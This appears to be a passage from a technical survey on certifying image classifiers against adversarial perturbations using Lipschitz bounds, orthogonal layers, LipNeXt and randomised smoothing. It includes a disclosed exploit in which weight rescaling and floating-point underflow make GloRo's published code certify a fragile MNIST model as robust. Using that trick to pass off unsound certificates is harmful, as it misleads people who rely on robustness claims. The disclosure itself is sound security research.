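| 1.0 | 17.69 | 1.39 | 0.94 | 2.02 |

The spectral norm penalty and the Parseval constraint hardly differed from weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this to the missing margin term and to batch normalisation, which divides each channel by its standard deviation. If a penalty halves a layer's weights, the standard deviation of its outputs also halves, and the division restores the original scale. Lipschitz-margin training includes the normalisation layers in L, so this rescaling can't undo the constraint. Even so, the median certified radius on SVHN was only about 0.029. A modified network reached more than 0.08, but its accuracy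 fell to 86%.

### GloRo's extra class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, turned the certificate into part of the classifier's output. Their networks, called GloRo Nets, have one more class than the data, written ⊥, which means that the network abstains. Suppose that j is the class with the highest score, y_i is the score of class i, and K_i is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of that score. For a required radius ε, the score of the extra class is

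y_⊥ = the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε over all i other than j.

The extra class's score, y_⊥, is found by taking each class other than the winner and adding to its score the most that this score could rise and the winner's could fall over a distance ε. The largest result is y_⊥. If it is below the winner's score, y_j, no perturbation of length ε can change the prediction. For example, if two classes score 5 and 2 and each score has a Lipschitz bound of 10, the extra class scores 4 at a radius of 0.1, so the network predicts the class that scored 5. At a radius of 0.2 the extra class scores 6, and the network abstains. GloRo also has a less conservative version that bounds the difference between the two scores directly.

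GloRo can be trained with the usual loss over all the classes. Because the correct label is never ⊥, this loss penalises an image unless the network both classifies it correctly and certifies it. Leino and colleagues got somewhat better results by adding two terms, one for accuracy and one for robustness. Lipschitz-margin training raises the scores of all the wrong classes, whereas GloRo adds a single score, set by the most competitive other class, which avoids penalising boundaries far from the image.

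The standard test on CIFAR-10 uses a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. A perturbation of this length can change one colour value in one pixel by 36 levels out of 255, or 1,296 of the image's 3,072 colour values by one level each. GloRo certified 58.4% of test images at this radius, about 7 percentage points more than the best earlier method with a deterministic guarantee, and classified 77.0% of clean images correctly. An iterative attack reduced accuracy to 69.2%, so the share of images classified correctly and robustly at this radius is between 58.4% and 69.2%.

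Part of that gap comes from GloRo's bound on the Lipschitz constant, which was 15.8 on CIFAR-10, while the steepest slope that Leino and colleagues could find was 11.0. They calculate that using 11.0 would have raised certified accuracy to about 64%, though the certificates would no longer be proofs. GloRo outperformed a competing method that used local bounds. Leino and colleagues also prove that, for any set of points that local constants can certify, some function with a suitable global constant can certify the same points, but training may not find that function.

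### Why orthogonal layers help

The product bound is too large when one layer's output does not lie along the direction that the next layer stretches most. An orthogonal matrix removes this problem because it has no such direction. By definition, a square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, and therefore

‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = xᵀx = ‖x‖².

An orthogonal matrix Q can change a vector's direction but not its length, so all its singular values are 1. For a chain of orthogonal matrices, the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant are therefore both 1.

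Spectral normalisation also gives a bound of 1, but a much looser one. Dividing a matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.5 by its spectral norm leaves 1, 0.33 and 0.17. If the singular directions of five such layers align, a difference between two images along the second direction shrinks to 0.4% of its original size. The margin between class scores is then tiny. Gradients shrink in the same way during backpropagation, which slows training.

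### Deriving an orthogonal matrix from free parameters

Gradient descent would soon destroy orthogonality if it changed the entries of Q freely. Most designs therefore train an unrestricted matrix θ and compute an orthogonal matrix from it. One construction uses the matrix exponential, and Singla and Feizi adapted it to convolutions in 2021. It starts with

A = θ − θᵀ.

Transposing A swaps the two terms, so Aᵀ = −A. A matrix with this property is called skew-symmetric. The exponential of A is the series

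Q = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

which has the same form as the series for the exponential of a number. Transposing each term replaces A with −A, so Qᵀ = exp(−A). The exponentials of two matrices multiply like those of numbers as long as the matrices commute, and A commutes with −A. Therefore

QᵀQ = exp(−A) exp(A) = exp(0) = I,

and Q is orthogonal for every choice of θ.

In two dimensions the result is a rotation. If A has rows (0, −t) and (t, 0), then A² is −t² times the identity, so the even terms of the series add up to cos t times the identity and the odd terms to (sin t)/t times A. Q is therefore the matrix with rows (cos t, −sin t) and (sin t, cos t), which rotates vectors by the angle t.

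Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) explain the construction as a flow in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*. If a point x moves with velocity Ax, its squared length changes at the rate 2xᵀAx. This rate is zero because a number equals its own transpose and Aᵀ = −A, so xᵀAx = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx. The point therefore stays at the same distance from the origin, and after one unit of time it reaches exp(A)x. A single straight step to x + Ax would give a squared length of ‖x‖² + ‖Ax‖². If the step instead uses the velocity at the midpoint between its start and end, the length stays the same, and the result is the Cayley transform, another known construction.

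Software has to cut the series off after a finite number of terms, so Q is only approximately orthogonal. The convolutional version has to recompute the series for every image, even after training.

### Other ways to build a layer

The table lists the main families, most of which Brau and colleagues cover in their tutorial. Here θ is a matrix of free parameters, A is θ − θᵀ, and b is a bias.

| Layer | Construction | Outcome |
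|---|---|---|
| Almost-orthogonal (AOL) | Divide column i of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ | Norm of at most 1, nearly orthogonal after training |
| Björck (BCOP) | Repeat θ ← θ(I + ½(I − θᵀθ)) | Approaches an orthogonal matrix |
| Skew orthogonal (SOC) | exp(A) | Orthogonal, up to the error from cutting off the series |
| Cholesky | θ(Rᵀ)⁻¹, where R is lower triangular and θᵀθ = RRᵀ | Orthogonal |
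| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Orthogonal |
| LOT | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | Orthogonal |
| Block reflector (BRO) | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Orthogonal |
| Convex potential (CPL) | x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀReLU(θx + b) | 1-Lipschitz, includes the activation |
| SLL | Similar to CPL, with a separate scaling factor for each hidden unit | 1-Lipschitz, includes the activation |
| Sandwich | An activation between two blocks of one orthogonal matrix | 1-Lipschitz, includes the activation |
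| Manifold optimisation | Train the weight matrix itself, with steps that keep it orthogonal | Orthogonal |

Convolutions complicate most of these designs. The Cayley, LOT and BRO layers use a Fourier transform to split the convolution into one small matrix per spatial frequency, then make each one orthogonal. The resulting filters are as large as the image, so even after training the layer has to apply a Fourier transform and its inverse. Brau and colleagues do not rank the families, because the best choice depends on the available memory, the architecture and the radius to certify. *Orthogonium* (2026) collects many of them in one library.

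The convex potential layer of Meunier and colleagues has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 without being orthogonal. Its Jacobian is I − (2/‖θ‖²)θᵀDθ, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The eigenvalues of θᵀDθ lie between 0 and ‖θ‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. Since the Jacobian is symmetric, its norm is at most 1. The layer subtracts each ReLU's contribution from x, so a ReLU that is off leaves x unchanged.

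### Activations that preserve length

ReLU loses much of the norm that orthogonal matrices preserve, because it sets negative numbers to zero. The network for |x| from the earlier examples, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has two weight matrices of norm √2. If we divide each by √2 to get a product bound of 1, the network computes |x|/2. Its slope and any margin it produces are only half of what the bound allows.

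The usual replacement is MinMax, a special case of the GroupSort activation that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2019. It takes the numbers in pairs and puts the larger one first. Because sorting only rearranges the numbers, it preserves the vector's length, and its Jacobian at almost every input is a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal. With MinMax, the same example reaches full slope using two matrices of norm 1. The first matrix turns x into (x, −x)/√2, MinMax sorts this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second matrix, the row (1, −1)/√2, turns the result into |x|.

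MinMax preserves the length of small changes but can still bring distant inputs together, as in this example, where 3 and −3 both become 3. A classifier needs this ability to give very different images of a cat the same label. Leino and colleagues found that GloRo Nets had substantially higher certified accuracy with MinMax than with ReLU.

ReLU does work in layers that keep a copy of their input. For example, with θ = 1 and no bias, the convex potential layer computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose slope has magnitude 1 everywhere except at 0. Researchers disagree about how much a Lipschitz constant of 1 limits what a network can learn.

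### Training for margin with a fixed constant

With the Lipschitz constant L fixed at 1, training can increase the certified radius only by increasing the margin M. The radius is M/√2, so a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.20 and a radius of 1 requires a margin of 1.41. The network has to produce these margins while its scores change no faster than the image does.

The ordinary loss has no target margin. A common alternative subtracts an offset of √2·ε from the correct class's score, then divides all the scores by a temperature before the softmax. Subtracting the offset is equivalent to adding it to every other class's score, as Lipschitz-margin training does. With two classes, a margin of 0.2 gives the correct class a probability of 0.55 at a temperature of 1, and 0.98 at a temperature of 0.05. At the low temperature, the image adds little to the loss, so training concentrates on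 images near the boundary. Training at the high temperature still favours larger margins on images that are already correct. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures help at larger radii but reduce clean accuracy.

Later losses are more selective about which classes and images they emphasise. One, called EMMA, adjusts the offset for each image to suit the closest rival class. The loss in BRONet, a 2025 classifier by Lai and colleagues built from block reflector layers, gives less weight to images whose margins are already large.

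### LipNeXt

Orthogonal layers allowed tight bounds but were slow because they relied on matrix inverses, series and Fourier transforms. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) tried to solve this problem and trained networks with up to two billion parameters. Most earlier 1-Lipschitz classifiers had fewer than 100 million.

The first change is to train the orthogonal matrix W directly. An ordinary gradient step from W to W − ηG, where G is the gradient and η is the learning rate, would break orthogonality. LipNeXt's method therefore looks at WᵀG, which is the sum of a symmetric part and a skew-symmetric part. The symmetric part would stretch or shrink vectors, so the method discards it and keeps only

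B = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2.

The update is then

W ← W exp(−ηB).

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices, so W stays in the set of orthogonal matrices (the orthogonal manifold). To first order, the step still reduces the loss by η times the sum of the squared entries of B, because the symmetric part of WᵀG has zero inner product with B.

This applies the same exponential as before only to the small change in each step, not to the whole weight matrix. Large networks train with learning rates of around 0.001, so ηB is tiny and a few terms of the series are enough. LipNeXt stops at the squared term when the square root of the sum of ηB's squared entries is below 0.05, and adds the third and fourth powers for larger steps. In the two-dimensional example with t = 0.03, stopping at the squared term lengthens vectors by about one part in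 ten million.

Such errors build up over thousands of steps, so at the end of each pass through the training data, LipNeXt computes the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ and replaces W with UVᵀ, which sets every singular value back to 1. It also periodically returns to an earlier W and applies only half of the change made since then, which steadies the training. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3% without the first correction and to 72.4% without the second.

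The steps come from Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each entry. The printed algorithm omits the multiplication by Wᵀ. Without it, the exponent is generally not skew-symmetric, so the result is generally not orthogonal. The omission is presumably a mistake in the write-up, since the paper's main formula includes the multiplication.

#### Shifts in place of convolutions

Nobody seems to have found a way to make such updates directly on the small filter of a convolution, and LipNeXt avoids filters. An orthogonal matrix R first mixes the channels at each position in the image. A sixteenth of the channels then shift one pixel up, a sixteenth down, a sixteenth left and a sixteenth right, while the other three quarters stay in place. Values that leave one edge come back at the opposite edge. Finally, Rᵀ undoes the mixing. A shift only rearranges numbers, so the whole operation preserves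 length. Each block lets a position receive information from its neighbours, and a stack of 32 blocks can pass it much further.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem. If a convolution with a single channel preserves length and wraps around at the edges, its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, either 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. To see why for a small filter on a row of pixels, suppose the filter has at least two nonzero entries, the first a and the last b. Take two images with one bright pixel each, spaced so that their filtered versions overlap in a single position. The original images are perpendicular, and a linear map that preserves length also preserves right angles, so the filtered images should be perpendicular too. But their dot product is ab, which is not zero.

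The theorem fails if the filter can be as large as the image, but Hu and colleagues don't state a limit on filter size. For example, on a row of four pixels, the filter (−½, ½, ½, ½) preserves length even though it has four nonzero entries. LipNeXt doesn't depend on the theorem, since its shifts preserve length regardless, but the theorem rules out alternatives only for small filters.

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 dropped from 73.2% to 53.6% without the shifts, and to 67.4% when all the channels were shifted, perhaps because the network then loses information about the original positions. LipNeXt also adds a learned number to every position before the shifts, which gives later layers information about location in the image. Like a bias, this number does not affect the Lipschitz constant.

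#### The β-Abs activation and the final layers

After the shifts, each block multiplies the channels by a second orthogonal matrix, adds a bias and applies an activation called β-Abs, which replaces a fraction β of the channels with their absolute values and leaves the others unchanged. Its slope in every channel is 1 or −1, so it preserves the length of small changes, as MinMax does.

With β = ½, β-Abs and MinMax are equivalent up to a rotation. Rotating two numbers a and b by 45° gives (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first and rotating back gives (a + b + |a − b|)/2, which is the larger of a and b, and (a + b − |a − b|)/2, which is the smaller. The orthogonal matrices around the activation can learn these rotations, so β-Abs can represent anything MinMax can, and β also adjusts the amount of nonlinearity. The best β tested was 0.75, which gave 73.2% certified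 accuracy, compared with 72.7% for MinMax.

At the end, LipNeXt replaces each channel with its Euclidean length over all positions. This step also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because the lengths of two vectors can't differ by more than the distance between the vectors. LipNeXt doesn't use attention, which in its standard form has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives Hu and colleagues' results for models trained without extra images. The last three columns show certified robust accuracy, in per cent, at each radius. LiResNet is an earlier residual network by some of the same researchers.

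| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| Cayley | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC | 27 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| LOT | 18 | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| CPL | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| LiResNet | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
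| LipNeXt, small | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

The large LipNeXt has the best clean accuracy and the best certified accuracy at 36/255, but it is almost four times the size of BRONet. A LipNeXt similar in size to BRONet leads it by 0.6 points at 36/255, which is close to the sampling error for 10,000 test images, and by 3.4 points at 108/255. AOL and SLL have higher certified accuracy at 108/255 than either LipNeXt, but much lower clean accuracy.

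The large LipNeXt certifies fewer images than the small one at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to overfitting on a small dataset, and reduced it by adding images from a generative model. With those images, a 512-million-parameter LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255, while a 68-million-parameter BRO network reached 87.2% and 78.3%. Closing the remaining gap with more data would probably take many more images, since Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

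### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs, and earlier 1-Lipschitz networks did poorly on it.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 | 40.3 |
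| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 |

Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3 points over prior work at this radius. LipNeXt improves on BRONet trained on generated images by only 0.5 points, and it has 23 times as many parameters. They did not train LipNeXt on generated images for ImageNet, so its best possible result may be higher.

A separate LipNeXt network of the same size, trained for a radius of 1, classified 41.0% of clean images correctly and certified 22.4%, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet. No single network therefore achieves both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. LiResNet is a weak comparison because it has only 51 million parameters, and the results don't include BRONet at this radius.

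The stronger argument for LipNeXt is that it makes large networks practical to train. On eight H100 processors, the billion-parameter version took 8.9 minutes for one pass through the training data, while the much smaller BRONet took 10.5 minutes. One reason is that LipNeXt can train with 16-bit numbers, whereas BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision.

Larger networks had higher certified accuracy, up to a point. In tests on 400 of the classes, at radius 1, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. With 2,048 channels, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% at 8 layers to 26.9% at 64, but was 26.8% at 128.

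The best LipNeXt on ImageNet still misclassifies or fails to certify 58.8% of the test images at a radius of 36/255. That radius is small, allowing a one-level change in fewer than 1% of the colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. Brau and colleagues' October 2026 tutorial covers no image classifier of this kind newer than LipNeXt.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify almost any classifier without changing its layers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Averaging over the noise limits how fast the vote can change. Brau and colleagues point out that, after a suitable rescaling, the vote shares have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. But software can only estimate the shares by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, typically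 set at about 0.1%. Sampling is also slow, using up to 100,000 noisy copies per image. Leino and colleagues needed over ten hours to certify the CIFAR-10 test set this way, compared with under half a second for GloRo. Smoothing certified 64.2% of the images at a radius of 36/255, against GloRo's 58.4%, although GloRo did slightly better on MNIST at a radius of 1.58. Lipschitz certificates involve no sampling error, but they are certain only if the bound is correct and the arithmetic is exact. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates caused by rounding in the network's own calculations.

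## How a computed bound can be too small

A certified radius is the margin divided by √2·L, so a program that underestimates L by 10% overstates the radius by 11%. The certificate can then cover images whose predicted class an attacker can change. The LipSDP-Network bound was wrong because its proof contained a false step. Other bounds are mathematically sound but come out too low because the software approximates a norm from below, measures the wrong matrix, stops a search early or rounds a number.

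For an ordinary network, the product bound is usually so far above the true constant that a small error in one layer doesn't bring it below that constant. Networks trained for tight bounds have a smaller margin. GloRo's bound on CIFAR-10 was only about 1.4 times the steepest slope that Leino and colleagues found, so underestimating the bound by about 30% would have put it below a slope that the network has.

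### Power iteration approaches from below

Power iteration measures how much the matrix stretches one particular vector. Its estimate therefore can't exceed the spectral norm, apart from rounding, and equals it only if the vector points in a direction the matrix stretches most.

Suppose power iteration is applied to the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.95, whose norm is 1, starting from (1, 1)/√2. The first estimate is √((1 + 0.9025)/2), or 0.975. Ten further rounds raise it only to 0.994 because the two singular values are so close. In a chain of ten such layers, the true constant is 1, but the product of the first estimates is 0.78, which would overstate every certified radius computed from it by 28%. If the iteration started from (0, 1), the estimate would stay at 0.95 however many rounds were run. A random start almost never lies exactly in that direction, but it can be close enough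 to slow the method down.

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, measured how much power iteration underestimates the spectral norm of random 2,000 by 1,000 matrices. On average, its estimate was 3.3% too low after 10 iterations, 0.14% after 100 and 0.0002% after 1,000.

The shortfall can also push a mathematically valid upper bound below the true norm. Singla and Feizi had proposed bounding a convolution by the smallest of four matrix norms, which they computed by power iteration. On one layer of ResNet18, an image classifier, this gave 2.03, where a reference calculation gave 2.05. The reference was itself 100 rounds of power iteration, so the true norm is at least 2.05. The layer's filters cover a single pixel, and in that case the formula equals the true norm, so any underestimate in computing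 it gives a bound that is too small. On the layers with larger filters, the computed bound was well above the reference.

The shortfall hardly matters during training, when nobody relies on the estimates as proofs. A certificate requires a separate, more careful calculation after training.

### The wrong matrix for a convolution

Yoshida and Miyato reshaped a convolution's weights into a matrix with one row per output channel. Power iteration on this matrix usually gives the wrong norm for the convolution, even if the iteration is exact.

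The smallest example is the filter [1, 1], which adds each pixel to its neighbour. As a matrix with one row and two columns, it has a norm of √2. If the filter is applied to a row of equal pixels, wrapping around at the end, every output is twice the input, so the convolution has a norm of at least 2. The norm can't be more than 2, because the output is always the sum of the row and a shifted copy with the same Euclidean norm. A certificate based on √2 would overstate the radius by 41% for this one layer.

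The reshaped matrix describes how the filter acts on a single patch of the image. A convolution applies the filter to overlapping patches, so with a filter of k by k pixels, each pixel can affect the outputs of up to k² patches. The norm of the convolution can therefore be up to k times the norm of the reshaped matrix. A 3 by 3 filter with nine equal weights reaches this limit when the image wraps around. The convolution's norm is never smaller than the reshaped matrix's norm if the filter fits inside the image, because some image that is zero outside one patch is already amplified by at least that much.

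Miyato and colleagues used the same reshaping for spectral normalisation. Their convolutional layers can therefore still have a norm above 1 after normalisation, so they don't guarantee a product bound of 1 for the whole network. This did not undermine their results, because they were training image generators and didn't certify anything.

Using the reshaped matrix's norm instead of the convolution's true norm may hardly matter for regularisation. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, compared limits on the two norms, using a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Both gave the same best accuracy once tuned. The best limit was 0.2 for the reshaped matrix and 0.5 for the convolution, so a limit tuned for one norm can't simply be reused for the other.

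### Local search in Greedy SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux list Greedy SeqLip among the upper bounds in their results, but they more cautiously call its AlexNet figure an "upper bound approximation". The method uses gradient ascent, which can stop at a local maximum and miss the worst on/off pattern.

In the earlier example with three hidden units, a search that starts from the longest vector stops at 3, although the true constant is 4. A radius based on 3 would be a third too large.

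Keeping only the 200 largest singular values can also lower the result. It amounts to deleting rows and columns from the matrices whose norms SeqLip maximises, which can't increase those norms.

Where Scaman and Virmaux could check the greedy search against the exact SeqLip value, it fell only slightly short. On the ten-layer synthetic network, the greedy value was 2,463.36 and the exact value was 2,463.44. Both are far above the Lipschitz constant estimated by grid search. The greedy value for AlexNet is probably also above the true constant, but only AutoLip's larger bound is proven to be.

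### Rounding and the errors in GloRo's code

Computers store most numbers to a fixed precision, about seven significant digits in the 32-bit format common in deep learning. Rounding can therefore make a computed norm slightly too low even when the algorithm is exact. Very small numbers are a bigger problem because the computer may replace them with zero.

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found a case of this in the code that Leino and colleagues published for GloRo. They built a network with one input and two weights of about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ and −1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The difference between its two scores has a Lipschitz constant of about 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸, but GloRo's code computed 0, presumably because the square of such a number is too small to store. With L = 0 the radius is infinite, so the code certified every output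 at every distance.

A second error involved the rescaling step of power iteration. GloRo's code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing by it, a common precaution against dividing by zero. This addition makes almost no difference unless the length is itself tiny.

Suppose a layer has a single weight of 10⁻⁵. One round multiplies a vector of length 1 by the square of the weight, which leaves a length of 10⁻¹⁰. The code then divides the vector by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, so its new length is 0.09 instead of 1, and the length shrinks further in later rounds. The code estimated the layer's norm as 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low.

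An adversary can deliberately make the error far larger. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier to 98.45% accuracy, without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. In exact arithmetic these changes cancel, so the product bound should stay the same. But GloRo's code uses power iteration for every layer except the last, and its estimate for the shrunken layer became far too small.

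The code reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then searched for adversarial examples within that distance and found them for 8,682 of the certified test images. Even if every other image was safe, the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

Someone could use this to publish a fragile model as a robust one, and anyone who checked the claim with GloRo's code would get the same false figure. Normal training is unlikely to produce such extreme weights. On the networks that Tobler and colleagues trained normally, GloRo's results were very close to those of a verified program.

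The third flaw concerned the margin and would remain even if L were correct. When computing the score of GloRo's extra class, the code should exclude only the winning class, but it excluded every class whose score equalled the winner's. If all the scores are equal, no rival remains, and the code certifies the output at any radius, although the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs whose scores were all zero on models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They reported the rescaling and equal-score errors to GloRo's developers. The underflow to zero is harder to fix because it comes from floating-point arithmetic itself.

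### Exact singular values of a convolution

Sedghi and colleagues solved the reshaping problem with two lines of code. The first applies the kind of Fourier transform that Szegedy and colleagues had used on AlexNet, which gives one small matrix per frequency. The second computes the singular values of all these matrices. They proved that these values together are exactly the singular values of the convolution. For the filter [1, 1], each matrix is a single number, 1 + e^(iθ), where θ is the frequency. Its magnitude is largest at θ = 0, where it is 2.

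For an image of n by n pixels with m channels, the number of operations grows as n²m²(m + log n), compared with n⁶m³ for the full matrix. With 32 by 32 pixels and 64 channels, that is roughly a million times fewer operations. The calculation is still slow for large networks. Delattre and colleagues needed 185 seconds for the layers of ResNet18. When they used the method at every training step on CIFAR-10, each pass through the data took almost two hours, compared with 11 seconds without regularisation.

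The result is exact only for convolutions that wrap around at the edges and move one pixel at a time. Most networks surround the image with zeros, which can make the norm larger than the computed value. On a row of three pixels, the filter [1, −1] has a norm of 1.73 with wrapping and 1.80 with zeros. For one layer of ResNet18, the method gave 4.39, while the power iteration reference for zero padding gave 4.41. Running the calculation for an image k − 1 pixels wider and taller gives a valid bound, because the larger wrapped convolution contains the zero-padded one.

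### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues replaced power iteration with a method that approaches the norm from above. Gram iteration repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose:

G₀ = W, then G_{t+1} = G_tᵀG_t.

Each round squares all the singular values. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm, so after t rounds

‖W‖ ≤ ‖G_t‖_F^(1/2ᵗ).

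The right-hand side is the sum of σᵢ^p, raised to the power 1/p, where the σᵢ are the singular values of W and p = 2^(t+1). Each time t increases by 1, p doubles, so the largest singular value quickly dominates the sum. The table compares the two methods on the matrix with diagonal entries 1 and 0.95.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.975 | 1.379 |
| 1 | 0.978 | 1.161 |
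| 2 | 0.980 | 1.066 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 1.006 |
| 6 | 0.989 | 1.00001 |

Stopping early is safe because it gives a looser bound instead of a false one. The matrix entries grow or shrink very fast, so the software has to rescale the matrix in each round and undo the rescaling at the end. Without this correction, the result would no longer be a bound.

A round of Gram iteration takes more computation than a round of power iteration because it multiplies whole matrices rather than a matrix by a vector. On a graphics processor, the difference in running time is modest. For the random matrices of 2,000 by 1,000 entries, ten rounds of Gram iteration took 1.8 milliseconds and gave a result 0.0007% too high, while power iteration took 1.1 milliseconds and gave a result 3.3% too low. For convolutions, Delattre and colleagues apply Gram iteration to the small matrices from the Fourier transform. This took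 0.039 seconds for all of ResNet18, but it also assumes that the image wraps around.

Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024) removed that assumption in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* by convolving the filter with itself in each round. The filter nearly doubles in width every time, so a 3 by 3 filter is 65 pixels wide after five rounds. They also allow other norms in place of the Frobenius norm, including the largest row sum of absolute values. They state that their theorem gives an upper bound even before the first round, which is false for row sums. A matrix with one column and two entries of 1 has a largest row sum of 1 but a spectral norm of √2. After one or more rounds, the matrix is symmetric and the bound holds.

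### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Gram iteration does not protect against rounding or programming errors. Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a proof that the code meets its specification. Here, the specification is that if the program certifies an output at some radius, no input within that radius of the original input changes the prediction. The proof assumes a few standard facts, such as that the Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm.

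The program uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. The fractions would grow too long to handle during Gram iteration, so the program cuts them to 16 decimal places after each step and adds an upper bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots with a method whose result is never below the true root. On the network with weights of 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, it gives a bound of 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is far too large but still valid.

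Tobler and colleagues trained three networks with GloRo's method and certified them on a laptop. Accuracies are in per cent, and the time covers computing the Lipschitz bounds once.

| Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified, verified code | Certified, GloRo's code | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4 | 95.40 | 95.41 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1 | 79.54 | 79.57 | 20 minutes |
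| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7 | 35.95 | 36.17 | 19 hours |

Each output then takes about 8 milliseconds to certify. The proof barely reduces certified accuracy, but the program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which explains the poor results on CIFAR-10. Tobler and colleagues cite 78.1%, from a more advanced architecture, as the best unverified figure at that radius.

The specification also models the network's scores as exact. A real network rounds them, so a certificate from the verified program could still fail in the way Murray demonstrated in 2026.

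## Whether a small Lipschitz constant costs accuracy

Networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant usually classify fewer clean images correctly than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues reached 77.0% clean accuracy with GloRo, against 85.7% for an ordinarily trained network of the same size. On Tiny-ImageNet, the difference was only 0.4 percentage points, but both networks were right just 36% of the time. Networks with a small constant may be unable to represent accurate classifiers, or training may fail to find the accurate ones that exist.

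### What the product bound rules out

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, proved that ReLU networks whose product bound in the max norm is at most k cannot represent every function with a Lipschitz constant of k. Their simplest example is |x|, whose constant is 1. The network for |x| used in earlier sections has a product bound of 2, and they showed that no other stack of linear layers and ReLUs that computes |x| has a smaller one.

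The proof follows the slope of a function along a straight line through the input space. Huster and colleagues define the function's intrinsic variability as the total amount by which its slope rises and falls, plus the size of the slope at each far end of the line. The slope of |x| jumps from −1 to 1, which counts as 2, and each end adds 1, so the total is 4. The intrinsic variability of a network can grow only in a limited way:

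1. Along the line, each input coordinate has a constant slope of at most 1, so its variability is at most 2.
2. A linear layer forms weighted sums. It multiplies the largest variability by at most its largest row sum of absolute weights, which is its norm in this setting.
3. A ReLU never increases the variability. For example, a straight line of slope 1 has a variability of 2. After clipping, its slope goes from 0 to 1, which counts as 1, and the slope of 1 at the far end brings the total back to 2.

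The variability of the whole network is therefore at most 2k. Since |x| has a variability of 4, k must be at least 2.

The limit is more severe for functions that change direction often. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine corners has a variability of 20, so its product bound is at least 10, although its true constant is 1. Certificates based on the product bound would have at most a tenth of the radius the true constant allows.

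Huster and colleagues extend the theorem to the Euclidean norm in one sentence, claiming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its max norm. This is false for the column (1, 1), which has spectral norm √2 and max norm 1. Even if the claim were true, the limit proved for the max-norm family of networks would not carry over to the Euclidean family, because the Euclidean family would be larger.

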